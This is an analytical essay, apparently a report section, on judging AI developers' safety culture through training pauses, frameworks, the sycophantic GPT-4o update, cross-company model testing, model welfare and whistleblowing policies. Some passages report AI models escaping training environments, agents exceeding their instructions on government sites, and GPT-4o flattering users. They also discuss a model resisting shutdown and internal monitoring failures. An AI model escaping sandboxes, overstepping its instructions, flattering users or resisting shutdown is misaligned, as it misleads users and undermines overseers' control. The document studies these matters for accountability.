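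Outsiders disagreed about what the pause showed. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), former OpenAI board member Helen Toner called it a positive sign and said what matters is taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not the length of the delay. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort but would have lost more researchers without a pause. Several people who had led safety work at the company had recently left. If he is right, OpenAI also had a commercial motive for the pause.

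Online commenters quoted by Yicai were more suspicious and asked how anyone outside OpenAI could check that it had finished strengthening its systems. Some called the pause marketing, and one wondered whether "paused for safety" would become the standard excuse for a training run that had gone badly. There's no evidence that this happened at OpenAI, but the suspicion is reasonable because outsiders would see the same announcement whether the company had paused for safety or was hiding a failed run.

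No threshold is known to have required the September pause. The escape was fairly harmless, since the model was seeking help with a research question, and a proactive company might stop this much work after a small failure because it treats the failure as a near miss. But OpenAI was also under intense pressure. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported that the decision came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. News had also just come out that one of its agents had bypassed restrictions on an Australian government portal in June.

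The details of the escape also cast doubt on the August reforms, which included the 30-minute limit for pausing after a severe alert. On September 20, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. The rule seems intended for incidents like an escape from a closed environment, but a month after OpenAI announced it, people did not act in time.

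The terms for resuming in September were vague. OpenAI told the public that it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and outsiders cannot inspect that confidence. OpenAI later published evidence in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, dated October 23, which explains how the company built an offline training environment and used its strongest models to attack it. Those models found ways to escape from protected virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. An account that lists such failures is more believable than one in which every test passes. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI now bars internet access during frontier training.

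But this account came 22 days after OpenAI restarted training, too late for outsiders to object. The day before, METR and Redwood Research had reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. They tested the company's monitoring as it stood in July, so their findings do not show that the October safeguards were inadequate. OpenAI has said it expects to need more pauses, and those may be easier to judge. If it pauses again when no journalist or senator is asking about an incident, that will be stronger evidence than either pause in 2026.

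### Anthropic's unannounced pause and its announced delay

In mid-August, while OpenAI was pausing, Anthropic argued that its most capable models would not require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report it had published. About two weeks later, the public learned that Anthropic had paused some work as well. Mills and Sabin (2026) report in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that, after the three incidents it had disclosed in July, the company stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and suspended the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning.

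The two statements don't strictly conflict, because Anthropic's August argument was about advancing capabilities, while the pauses gave it time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments. Still, a reader of the August argument would probably have concluded that Anthropic had not paused any work.

An unannounced pause fails the check about stating a reason at the time, but it also rules out one of the most common suspicions, that the company paused for publicity. The exit criteria for reassigned staff are a good sign too, because they make the end of the pause depend on finished work instead of a date. Outsiders could learn much more if Anthropic published the criteria and the results. As with OpenAI's August pause, the main limitation is that all of this came after incidents.

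Anthropic said its next delay had no such trigger. On November 24, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that, according to a spokesperson, Anthropic had delayed pretraining for a recent model to allow for more security. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. Six days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Amodei called the decision proactive and said no security incident or credible concern about one had prompted it.

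Outsiders can't see when a company planned to start pretraining, and a shortage of chips would produce the same gap as a deliberate delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more powerful models to projects that included alignment, which makes its stated reason for the delay more credible. Reassigning that many people is expensive, and a false claim would be risky because so many employees would know it was false.

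The timing of the announcement is less favorable. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already listed its shares on November 19, in an offering that raised $81 billion. Announcing the delay before the listing might have reduced what investors were willing to pay, so it would have been a costlier signal. The first public mention of the delay also came in response to a story in which more than two dozen people described internal fears about unreleased models. The story put pressure on Anthropic to disclose the delay, but not necessarily to make it, since Anthropic had planned to start the run that same month.

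Anthropic has not given a measurable condition for starting pretraining. Amodei said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*), but only Anthropic can say whether it is satisfied. It could help outsiders judge its progress by publishing what the reassigned staff achieved, or by letting an independent team try to steal the weights and report how far it got. If pretraining begins in January without any such account, the delay will be weaker evidence of a strong safety culture than it is now.

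Some critics think the six-week delay is far too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowing down and probably an international agreement. Lifland may be right, but the delay can be much too short to make superintelligent AI safe and still be informative about the company that chose it.

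### Why companies weakened their pledges to pause

Developers were also withdrawing promises to pause while they made these voluntary delays. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to stop development if their systems reached specified danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns, which is a reason to check the reviewers' description against the policies themselves.

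The main reason companies give for not delaying or restricting releases on their own is competition. When Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026, it argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. Google DeepMind has similarly said that some safeguards do much less good unless the whole field adopts them. Since 2025, OpenAI has reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI announces the change. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

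OpenAI also argues that its rules are out of date. It told Axios in August that it was rewriting its framework, most of which dates from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. The Hugging Face incident supports this argument because it happened during an internal test, and a framework written mainly for releases would be a poor guide to that kind of hazard.

The competition argument has some force, but a frontier developer nearly always has a competitor close behind, so a pledge to pause unless competitors carry on would almost never apply. Recent events also suggest that companies can slow down alone for a while. OpenAI did so in August although it was behind on revenue, and Anthropic is doing so now. A two-year pause may well be impossible for any company acting alone, but a promise to pause for six weeks would be much easier to keep.

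Competitors could in principle solve the problem by agreeing to slow down together, but that has legal risks. According to TechSpot, Altman's support for Amodei's call to slow development has already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

A delay that a developer's earlier pledge would have required counts as keeping that pledge, even if the developer has since weakened it. Anthropic had agreed to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities. Axios reports that the company softened that language in February, the same month that staff began using Mythos Preview.

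### Whether discretion is worse than a rule

In an earlier essay, published in September, Amodei argued for slowing down and wrote that Anthropic has tried to put "caution over speed and prudence over profit" (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares. Underlying his criticism is a general objection to voluntary delays, which is that a company remains free to release the model, and outsiders can neither predict its decision nor enforce it.

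A developer's decisions are usually easier to predict when its framework requires them. Anyone who had read OpenAI's framework could have predicted that work on Astra would slow down once the test results came in, but reading Anthropic's policy would not have helped anyone predict the Mythos Preview decision. This matters to others who have to plan. A competitor that is willing to hold back a similar model only if Anthropic does the same can't rely on Anthropic's discretion, and nobody can assume that a future chief executive would make the same choice.

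Rules are harder to enforce than the objection suggests. SB 53 makes OpenAI's framework binding, but the fines are tiny for a company with billions of dollars in quarterly revenue. OpenAI also runs the tests and decides whether a model has reached a threshold. Its finding that it "cannot rule out" critical capabilities was a judgement, and a less cautious team could have judged differently. A company can also rewrite its framework, as OpenAI began to do in the month the framework first required it to slow down.

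Safety frameworks also have gaps. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy would have allowed the company to make Mythos Preview generally available, and even a policy that covered hacking could fail to cover the next unexpected risk.

The objection is right about what the public can rely on, but voluntary delays are still evidence of a company's culture because the company could have chosen not to delay. A calculative company would have done much the same as OpenAI did when it slowed work on Astra, because a rule was in place. Anthropic's decision on Mythos Preview better distinguishes the two stages.

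The comparison would be unfair if OpenAI, which was worried about the same hazard, got no credit for promising in advance to act on it. The company deserves some credit for adopting a cybersecurity threshold in 2023, when that required no sacrifice, and more for keeping to it in 2026, when that required a large one.

The companies with the best claim to a proactive culture should be those that keep their rules, sometimes go beyond them, and then turn what they learned into new rules. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for responding to alerts is one such rule, though its staff missed it in September. Amodei now supports laws that would block the training or release of models at certain capability levels unless safety had improved to match, which would bind Anthropic's competitors too. Anthropic has also begun an experiment in which, after training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14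 days before using that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei hopes to formalize such steps over time. If Anthropic writes the waiting period into its safety framework, SB 53 will make it binding, but until then the company can end it at any time.

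## Judging safety work outside the framework's scope

A frontier developer decides whether to hold back a launch only a few times a year, but its managers constantly choose which hazards their staff should study. If they fund work on a hazard that the safety framework leaves out, no threshold required it, so the work may be evidence of a proactive culture. An assessor first has to establish what the framework leaves out, which is harder when a company has two frameworks, as some now do.

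### What the current frameworks cover

The table compares the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). OpenAI's framework is the oldest of the three, but the company was still applying it on September 1, 2026, when its *Path to Astra* named Astra as OpenAI's first model at the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

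| Risk | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | None | Research only | Threshold |
| Cyberattacks | None | Threshold | Threshold |
| Automated AI research | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Misaligned models | Threshold | Research only | Threshold |
| Harmful manipulation | None | None | Threshold |

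"Research only" means OpenAI's Research Categories, capabilities it studies but does not yet test for at every major launch. A risk gets a threshold only if it meets five criteria: the route to harm is plausible, OpenAI can measure the capability, and the harm is new, severe, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A harm that builds up slowly across millions of conversations tends to fail the last criterion, however large it becomes. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in April 2025 because it did not fit the definition of severe harm.

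OpenAI's second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, is broader than the first. It explains how the company meets California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, and it covers harmful manipulation and loss of control. Its threshold for severe harm is also much lower, at about the level in SB 53. But OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and has set no risk levels for it, reasoning that monitoring after release may work better than testing before.

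An assessor who read only the Preparedness Framework would wrongly conclude that any work OpenAI does on manipulation is voluntary. OpenAI designates the Governance Framework, not the Preparedness Framework, as its framework under SB 53, and Anthropic also addresses SB 53 in a separate compliance document. SB 53's fines may therefore not apply to a promise that appears only in a company's better-known policy.

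Some research that looks voluntary is part of a framework. Anthropic's policy includes plans for ambitious security projects and for alignment assessments that draw on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Anthropic calls these plans public goals rather than hard commitments, and promises to grade itself on them. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the research group GovAI considers this useful for transparency but notes that it still relies largely on self-reporting.

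### What falls outside all three

None of the three frameworks has a threshold for sycophancy (a model's tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests), emotional dependence on chatbots, discrimination, or possible harm to AI systems themselves. All three companies say they handle other harms through separate policies.

Developers choose to leave these harms out, since some frameworks include them. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Cohere's framework covers child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination, and NVIDIA's covers discrimination at scale. The harms are also serious. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes a growing number of lawsuits against OpenAI, Google and others alleging that chatbots encouraged or affirmed self-harm by users who then died by suicide.

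A narrow framework can still be sensible, since the people who have to follow it would probably read a document about everything less carefully. But it leaves out a lot of safety work, and whether that work gets done depends on the developer's culture.

### Four checks

An assessor can ask four things about work on a hazard outside the framework:

- Does it have staff and computing power?
- Has it ever changed a product or a launch?
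- Does the company publish results that embarrass it?
- Has it survived a reorganization?

The check on products and launches is usually the most informative, because a well-funded research group may have no influence on what the company sells. Reorganizations are the hardest to interpret because, as Hudson's account implies, breaking up a safety team can be a sign of either progress or decline.

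A dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team shows the difficulty, although that team worked on risks inside the framework. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI denied disbanding it. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI preparedness team* that nobody disputes the underlying arrangement, in which senior staff in existing teams are each responsible for one area, such as biological risk or cybersecurity. OpenAI added that they all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

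Constantin is concerned that no single team now has the whole picture. This matters because, as the Preparedness Framework warns, a model able both to hack and to act alone for long periods could get around OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring, which would compromise the company's ability to track every other risk. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, looks at all the risks together, so the loss may be smaller than it appears. An outsider could learn more by checking a year later whether the same people still own the work and still publish, and whether any of them has delayed a launch.

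### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of how this happened. The company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested alone. One rewarded the model during training for responses that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

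Before launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each model before release, said its behavior "felt" slightly off. They were mostly worried about its tone and style. They had not been asked to look for sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. Managers had to weigh the good results against a few testers' unease, and they decided to launch.

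By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

This resembles the case of the engineer and the false summaries. The testers noticed something that no criterion covered, and the company treated the lack of a criterion as permission to go ahead. The programmer Simon Willison thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and user trials over the people who had talked to the model. The company also had a commercial reason to trust the trials. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported in The New York Times in November 2025 that the new version had made users more likely to come back every day.

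OpenAI had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, its published rules for model behavior discouraged it, and its researchers were already working on emotional reliance. But OpenAI acknowledges that this research had not become part of the launch process. At the time, the work would have passed the check on staff and failed the one on launches, so an outsider who counted OpenAI's papers on emotional reliance would have got the wrong impression of the company.

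OpenAI then promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the metrics look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

OpenAI's promise about blocking launches concerns a central trait of a proactive company, but it came after harm and public ridicule, so it is weak evidence about the company's culture in April 2025. OpenAI's account of what happened deserves more credit because it disclosed that testers had raised doubts and managers had overruled them. Users could see the sycophancy for themselves, but nobody outside the company could have known about those decisions.

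OpenAI kept part of the promise quickly by including results on sycophancy in the system card for GPT-5, released that August. It did not announce until October that it would add emotional reliance to its standard tests for future models. The parents of a teenager who had died by suicide had sued the company two months earlier.

If OpenAI held back a model's launch because testers disliked the model, even though users liked it, that would settle the matter. OpenAI would be keeping a promise, but doing so would still be impressive because it would mean rejecting a more popular product on the testers' judgement.

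### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models

In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran some of their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. Both published their findings on August 27. No framework or law required them to do this.

Anthropic tested four OpenAI models for sycophancy, willingness to help with misuse, self-preservation and attempts to undermine oversight. It found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse, including requests about drugs and biological weapons. But it reported that o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, behaved at least as well as Claude overall, and found sycophancy in models from both companies. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following the right instructions when instructions conflicted, but were easier than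 o3 to trick into breaking their rules. In tests of factual accuracy, Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes.

A competitor is a useful tester because it has good tools and no reason to be lenient. But it does have a reason to be too harsh, so its most believable findings are those that go against its own interests, such as Anthropic's praise for OpenAI's o3. The two companies were on poor commercial terms. Wired reported at the beginning of August that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, though it would still allow safety testing.

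However, the companies gave up little by taking part. The models were already on sale, so the testers' findings could not delay a launch, and neither company showed the other its internal systems. Both could also expect good publicity. Many companies with an ordinary safety culture might have agreed to the same exercise, so a likelihood ratio of perhaps 1.3 seems fair.

The companies called the exercise a pilot. It would be much stronger evidence if they repeated it on unreleased models, or continued it after one company got poor results. In 2026 OpenAI went further in one respect by letting staff from METR and Redwood Research test its internal monitoring, and METR published the gaps they found.

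### Model welfare

In April 2025, Anthropic announced a research program on model welfare. The program studies whether AI systems might have experiences or interests that matter morally, and what a developer should do if they might. Anthropic has said it is highly uncertain about the answer.

The work has led to product changes. In August 2025, Anthropic let two Claude models end conversations with persistently abusive users as a last resort. Business Standard reported that in October 2026 Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models. The ban took effect on November 12. It covers extreme cases and exempts research, dark fiction and ordinary frustration.

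The program has strengths as an indicator of culture. No regulator or customer was demanding it, the hazard it addresses is very far from any capability threshold, and Anthropic risked ridicule by running it. A company that lets staff seriously pursue such a strange question may be more open to other unwelcome questions.

Commercial motives could also explain this work. Talk of a model's possible feelings makes the product sound remarkable, and it may attract researchers who care about the subject. The company has also given up little by changing the product, since the changes affect very few conversations. Concern for the welfare of models is weak evidence that the company is looking for hazards to people.

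Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, has a more serious objection. He argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer, and TechSpot reported in December 2026 that he called protecting model welfare "very dangerous". He reasons that a model that learns in training that its welfare matters will become very hard to control. Such a model could conclude that retraining or shutdown would harm it, and resist.

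Microsoft competes with Anthropic, but that doesn't affect whether Suleyman's argument is right. The argument applies much more to welfare measures that involve training than to rules about how customers may behave, which don't have to change the model at all. Anthropic trains Claude on a constitution, a document describing how the model should think and act. In it, Anthropic expresses concern for Claude's wellbeing and also asks Claude to put a very high priority on not undermining human oversight. Anthropic is betting that a model can hold both ideas, while Suleyman expects the concern for wellbeing to weaken the priority on oversight.

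Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model on documents that differ only in whether they say the model's welfare matters, then comparing how often each copy resists shutdown or evades monitoring. The result might depend on how capable the model is, so one reassuring experiment would not be enough.

Because of this objection, an assessor might also ask whether Anthropic has looked for this side effect and would publish an unfavorable result. A proactive company also looks for hazards in its own safety measures. If Suleyman is right, the program could reflect an admirable culture and still have made the models more dangerous. Unless the assessor knows more about such tests, the program deserves a ratio only slightly above 1.

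### Staff, computing power and the 20 percent promise

It is often hard to tell a serious program from a token one by its resources, and the field's most famous resource promise shows why.

In July 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The company said it would give this work 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over the next four years. In May 2024, the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more computing power and had never given it close to 20 percent.

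The promise also left unclear whether the team would get the 20 percent at once or spread over the four years, and the words "to date" fixed the amount while the company kept growing. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and tripled its capacity every year. It could have kept its promise by giving the team a constant 20 units, even as the team's share fell to 6.7 percent of the total after one year and 2.2 percent after two.

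The 20 percent in OpenAI's August 2026 estimate of monitoring costs is unrelated to the company's 2023 promise, and does not show that OpenAI kept that promise. The spending is on a safeguard rather than research, and it began after a serious accident. The figure is also a share of the monitored work only, and it varies substantially between workloads. If the monitored work takes up 30 percent of a company's computing power, monitoring would add about 6 percent. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports a spokesperson's statement that OpenAI will not pass the cost directly to customers.

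Outsiders can check some resource figures much better than others.

| Figure | Source | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent of computing power for Superalignment | OpenAI's promise in 2023 | Only through current and former staff |
| Monitoring overhead of about 20 percent | OpenAI's estimate in 2026 | No |
| More than 100 technical staff moved to work that included alignment | Anthropic in 2026 | Partly, since staff would know if it were false |
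| About $400,000 of free model access for an investigation | METR in 2026 | Largely, because the recipient reported it |

Another problem with headcounts is that companies decide who counts as safety staff. An engineer who stops customers from generating spam may be counted at one company and not at another. The Future of Life Institute's company survey includes nine questions on safety practices, frameworks and teams, and five of the nine companies the institute rated in July 2026 returned the survey. Their answers are useful but self-reported. Anthropic's stock market listing won't necessarily help, because accounting rules don't require companies to report safety research spending separately.

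The most useful figure would be the share of research computing power that goes to safety, reported every year with a published definition of what counts as safety. Even without it, an assessor can look at work that is hard to produce without resources, such as experiments on the company's largest models. Former employees are also a valuable source of information. The public learned about the Superalignment shortfall from people who had worked with the team.

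### Research that also sells the product

Critics object that much of what companies call safety research would happen anyway. Customers want models that follow instructions and don't invent facts, so work on those problems pays for itself. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed it partly with safety in mind, and it later helped make ChatGPT a commercial success. The thumbs-up signal in the GPT-4o update was closely related to this technique, so an idea from safety research eventually contributed to a new hazard.

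Some evidence supports a stronger version of the complaint. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues compared safety benchmarks with measures of general capability and found that scores on many of the safety benchmarks rise with capability. A company can therefore report progress on safety when it has only built a more capable model.

A model that invents fewer facts is still safer for a patient asking about a drug, whatever the company's motive. The criticism is about how well the research indicates a developer's safety culture. Suppose that 90 percent of proactive developers and 85 percent of the others work on reducing false answers. Finding such a program is then very weak evidence that a developer is proactive, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.06. If 40 percent of proactive developers and 15 percent of the others would make a model less flattering even if people used it less as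 a result, finding a developer that does so is stronger evidence, with a ratio of about 2.7.

The best evidence comes from cases where safety and sales conflict. Sycophancy is a good example because users may reward the behavior that harms them. An assessor should look for a fix that the company kept after usage fell, or a finding it published even though it made its product look worse than a competitor's. Sharing a method that the company could have kept secret as a selling point is also evidence, though companies sometimes share methods to set a standard that suits them.

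Safety research done for marketing usually appears alongside a launch, reports flattering results, and leads to little more once the product is out. A program that began with a launch may still become serious, so it is worth checking after a year whether the researchers are still there and whether the people building the next model have had to take their findings into account.

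## Judging how staff raise concerns and what happens next

Staff are usually the first to see a hazard inside an AI company, so a developer's safety culture depends heavily on what happens after an employee notices something wrong. Most of this happens out of public view.

### The path of a concern

The engineer's concern about a model listing steps it had never taken has to pass through six stages before it makes anyone safer, and it can fail at any of them.

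| Step | How it can fail | What outsiders can see | What they usually can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed | Nobody reads the logs. | Problems that users or outside researchers find first | Problems nobody has found |
| Voiced | The engineer expects trouble and stays quiet. | The written policy, and any published staff survey | Concerns that people kept to themselves |
| Received by someone with authority | The report stops with a manager who can't move the release date. | Which office takes reports | Whether the report reached a decision-maker |
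| Investigated | A reviewer checks the release criteria and closes the ticket. | An outside inquiry, if the company allows one | Who investigated, and what they could examine |
| Answered | The engineer hears nothing. | Deadlines in the policy | The reply |
| Acted on | Managers agree and change nothing. | A delayed launch, a new test or a published account | Whether the concern caused the change |

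In the two OpenAI cases described earlier, the handling of staff concerns failed at different points. The May 2026 warnings never reached the leaders who handled the July incident. The testers' unease about GPT-4o reached the managers, but they launched the model anyway.

A concern must pass every step to lead to action, so one weak step can make action unlikely even if the others work well. Suppose each of the six steps works nine times in ten. A hazard then has a 53 percent chance of leading to action (0.9^6). If fear lowers the chance that anyone speaks up from nine in ten to three in ten, the overall chance falls to 18 percent, even though the company investigates as well as before.

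Most people try to raise concerns internally first. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, cites data from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's program for rewarding tips. Three-quarters of award recipients had first tried to raise the matter inside their organization. But many of the current and former AI company staff interviewed for the appeal did not know, understand or trust their employer's reporting system. One felt uncomfortable even asking how it worked.

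### What the written policies contain

The policy is the easiest part of this path to inspect. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute used public documents and companies' own survey answers to score nine companies' policies from 0 to 10 on each of 29 items. It took most of the items from international standards and added some about AI. The table shows the results for the five highest scorers.

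| Group of items | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and who may use them (8 items) | 8 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation (7) | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigation (5) | 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Checks on the system itself (5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Provisions specific to AI safety (4) | 10 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

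Alibaba and Mistral averaged 0.5, and DeepSeek and Z.ai scored zero.

The gaps between the top three companies mean little. The overall figures match an average of the five group scores, so an item in a small group counts for more than one in a large group. Adding up the scores for all 29 items instead gives Anthropic 170 points and OpenAI 169.

The scores on individual items are more useful. Only Anthropic got full marks for an anonymous channel that lets investigators write back, which matters when they need to ask follow-up questions about a technical report. Only OpenAI got points for promising to confirm receipt within seven days. OpenAI and Google have a separate route for complaints about senior executives, while Anthropic scored zero on that item.

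The most relevant item for judging whether a company goes beyond compliance is what staff may report. OpenAI told the institute that its policy covers credible safety concerns that may not violate any specific policy, so the engineer's report about false summaries would qualify there, although it probably wouldn't under SB 53. However, OpenAI did not list misleading outsiders about a model's capabilities among the concerns its policy covers, and it scored 2 on the related item, where Anthropic, Google and Meta scored 10.

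OpenAI also answered that its board, compliance and legal department, and human resources department all help oversee reports. It scored 3 for having an independent recipient. Company lawyers are an awkward choice to hear a safety concern first because their job includes protecting the company from liability.

Having a whistleblowing policy is weak evidence of a safety culture, because the law now requires much of what these policies contain and companies published them under pressure. The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* describes how the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin nonprofit, campaigned for AI companies to publish their policies. One company, which AIWI has not named, responded with a cease-and-desist letter. The Information also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections,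 arguing that the protections could expose trade secrets. Anthropic later endorsed SB 53, which contains such protections.

### What the zeros mean

All nine companies scored zero on measuring whether their reporting systems work. The institute looked for regular tracking of outcomes, speed of investigation, appeals, retaliation and the satisfaction of people who file reports. All nine also scored zero on watching for retaliation for a year after an investigation ends, and on outside certification of the system.

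The institute gave a zero whenever it found no information, so these zeros don't show that the companies do none of this. None of the 16 whistleblowing questions in its company survey was about measuring effectiveness, so a company could have answered every question fully and still scored zero.

Another item shows how far a score can be from practice. Anthropic scored zero on whether it tells people within three months how their report is progressing. It presumably sends the monthly updates that SB 53 requires, but its policy doesn't promise them in a form that earned points. The act also requires companies to pass reports to directors every quarter, so someone must at least be collecting them.

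Collecting reports isn't enough to show whether the system works, because the files contain nothing about the people who stayed silent. The zeros show that outsiders can't tell from these companies' documents whether staff use the channels or get results. It therefore makes more sense to treat the items about checking the system as unknown than as failures. Without those items, Anthropic's average would rise from 5.7 to about 7.1 and OpenAI's from 5.4 to about 6.7.

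### Contracts that forbid criticism

A company's conduct can contradict a good policy. Non-disparagement agreements, which forbid current or former employees to criticize the company, are the clearest example because they block the second step for the people freest to speak.

In May 2024, the public learned that OpenAI had been pressing departing staff to sign very broad non-disparagement agreements or lose equity they had already earned. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) explains that the terms would have indefinitely barred former employees from criticizing OpenAI, even on the basis of public facts. OpenAI apologized and promised not to enforce the terms. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the equity provision.

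A few weeks later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter about AI safety that became known as "A Right to Warn". They asked companies not to forbid criticism about risks, to set up a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organization, and not to punish people who go public after other routes fail.

OpenAI's terms were strong evidence against its culture in 2024, but that evidence is now more than two years old. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it now has no non-disparagement clauses except where it and an employee have agreed not to criticize each other. Its confidentiality clauses can still limit some public disclosures, though not reports to regulators. Outsiders don't know how many such mutual agreements exist, or whether any cover people who worked on safety.

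In July 2024, Anthropic renounced non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements and said it would not enforce old agreements against people with safety concerns. It was not in a dispute with a particular whistleblower, but it acted after the OpenAI controversy and after a critic had written publicly that Anthropic used such clauses too. By then, Anthropic gave up little by doing this, so the announcement should count as only weak evidence of a safety culture that goes beyond compliance, with a likelihood ratio slightly above 1.

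Meta has gone to arbitration to enforce such an agreement. An emergency ruling bars Sarah Wynn-Williams, once Facebook's director of global public policy, from promoting her memoir, *Careless People*, or disparaging Meta, with a $50,000 penalty for each breach. Meta says she violated an agreement she signed when she left. Her complaints concern the conduct of a social media company and its executives, not the safety of AI models, but Meta's AI staff can still see how the company treats a critic. Meta scored zero on whether it states that such agreements can't block safety reports, so an employee with a concern about a model has little written reassurance.

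### Disputed dismissals

In January 2026, OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, an executive who had opposed its plan to allow erotic content in ChatGPT. The company cited sexual discrimination against a colleague, which Beiermeister denied, and said the dismissal had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. Her objection was about harm to users, a broad safety concern that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not cover. A proactive company would want to hear about such hazards. But the public evidence doesn't show why OpenAI fired her, and her opposition to the plan doesn't show that the misconduct allegation was false.

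A Google DeepMind AI engineer of Palestinian heritage has brought a claim to a British employment tribunal, alleging that Google unfairly dismissed him after he protested against its military AI work for Israel. Google disputes his account and denies that it fired him for expressing opinions. His concern was about who uses AI and for what, rather than about a model behaving dangerously, but how a company treats moral objections may influence whether staff raise technical ones.

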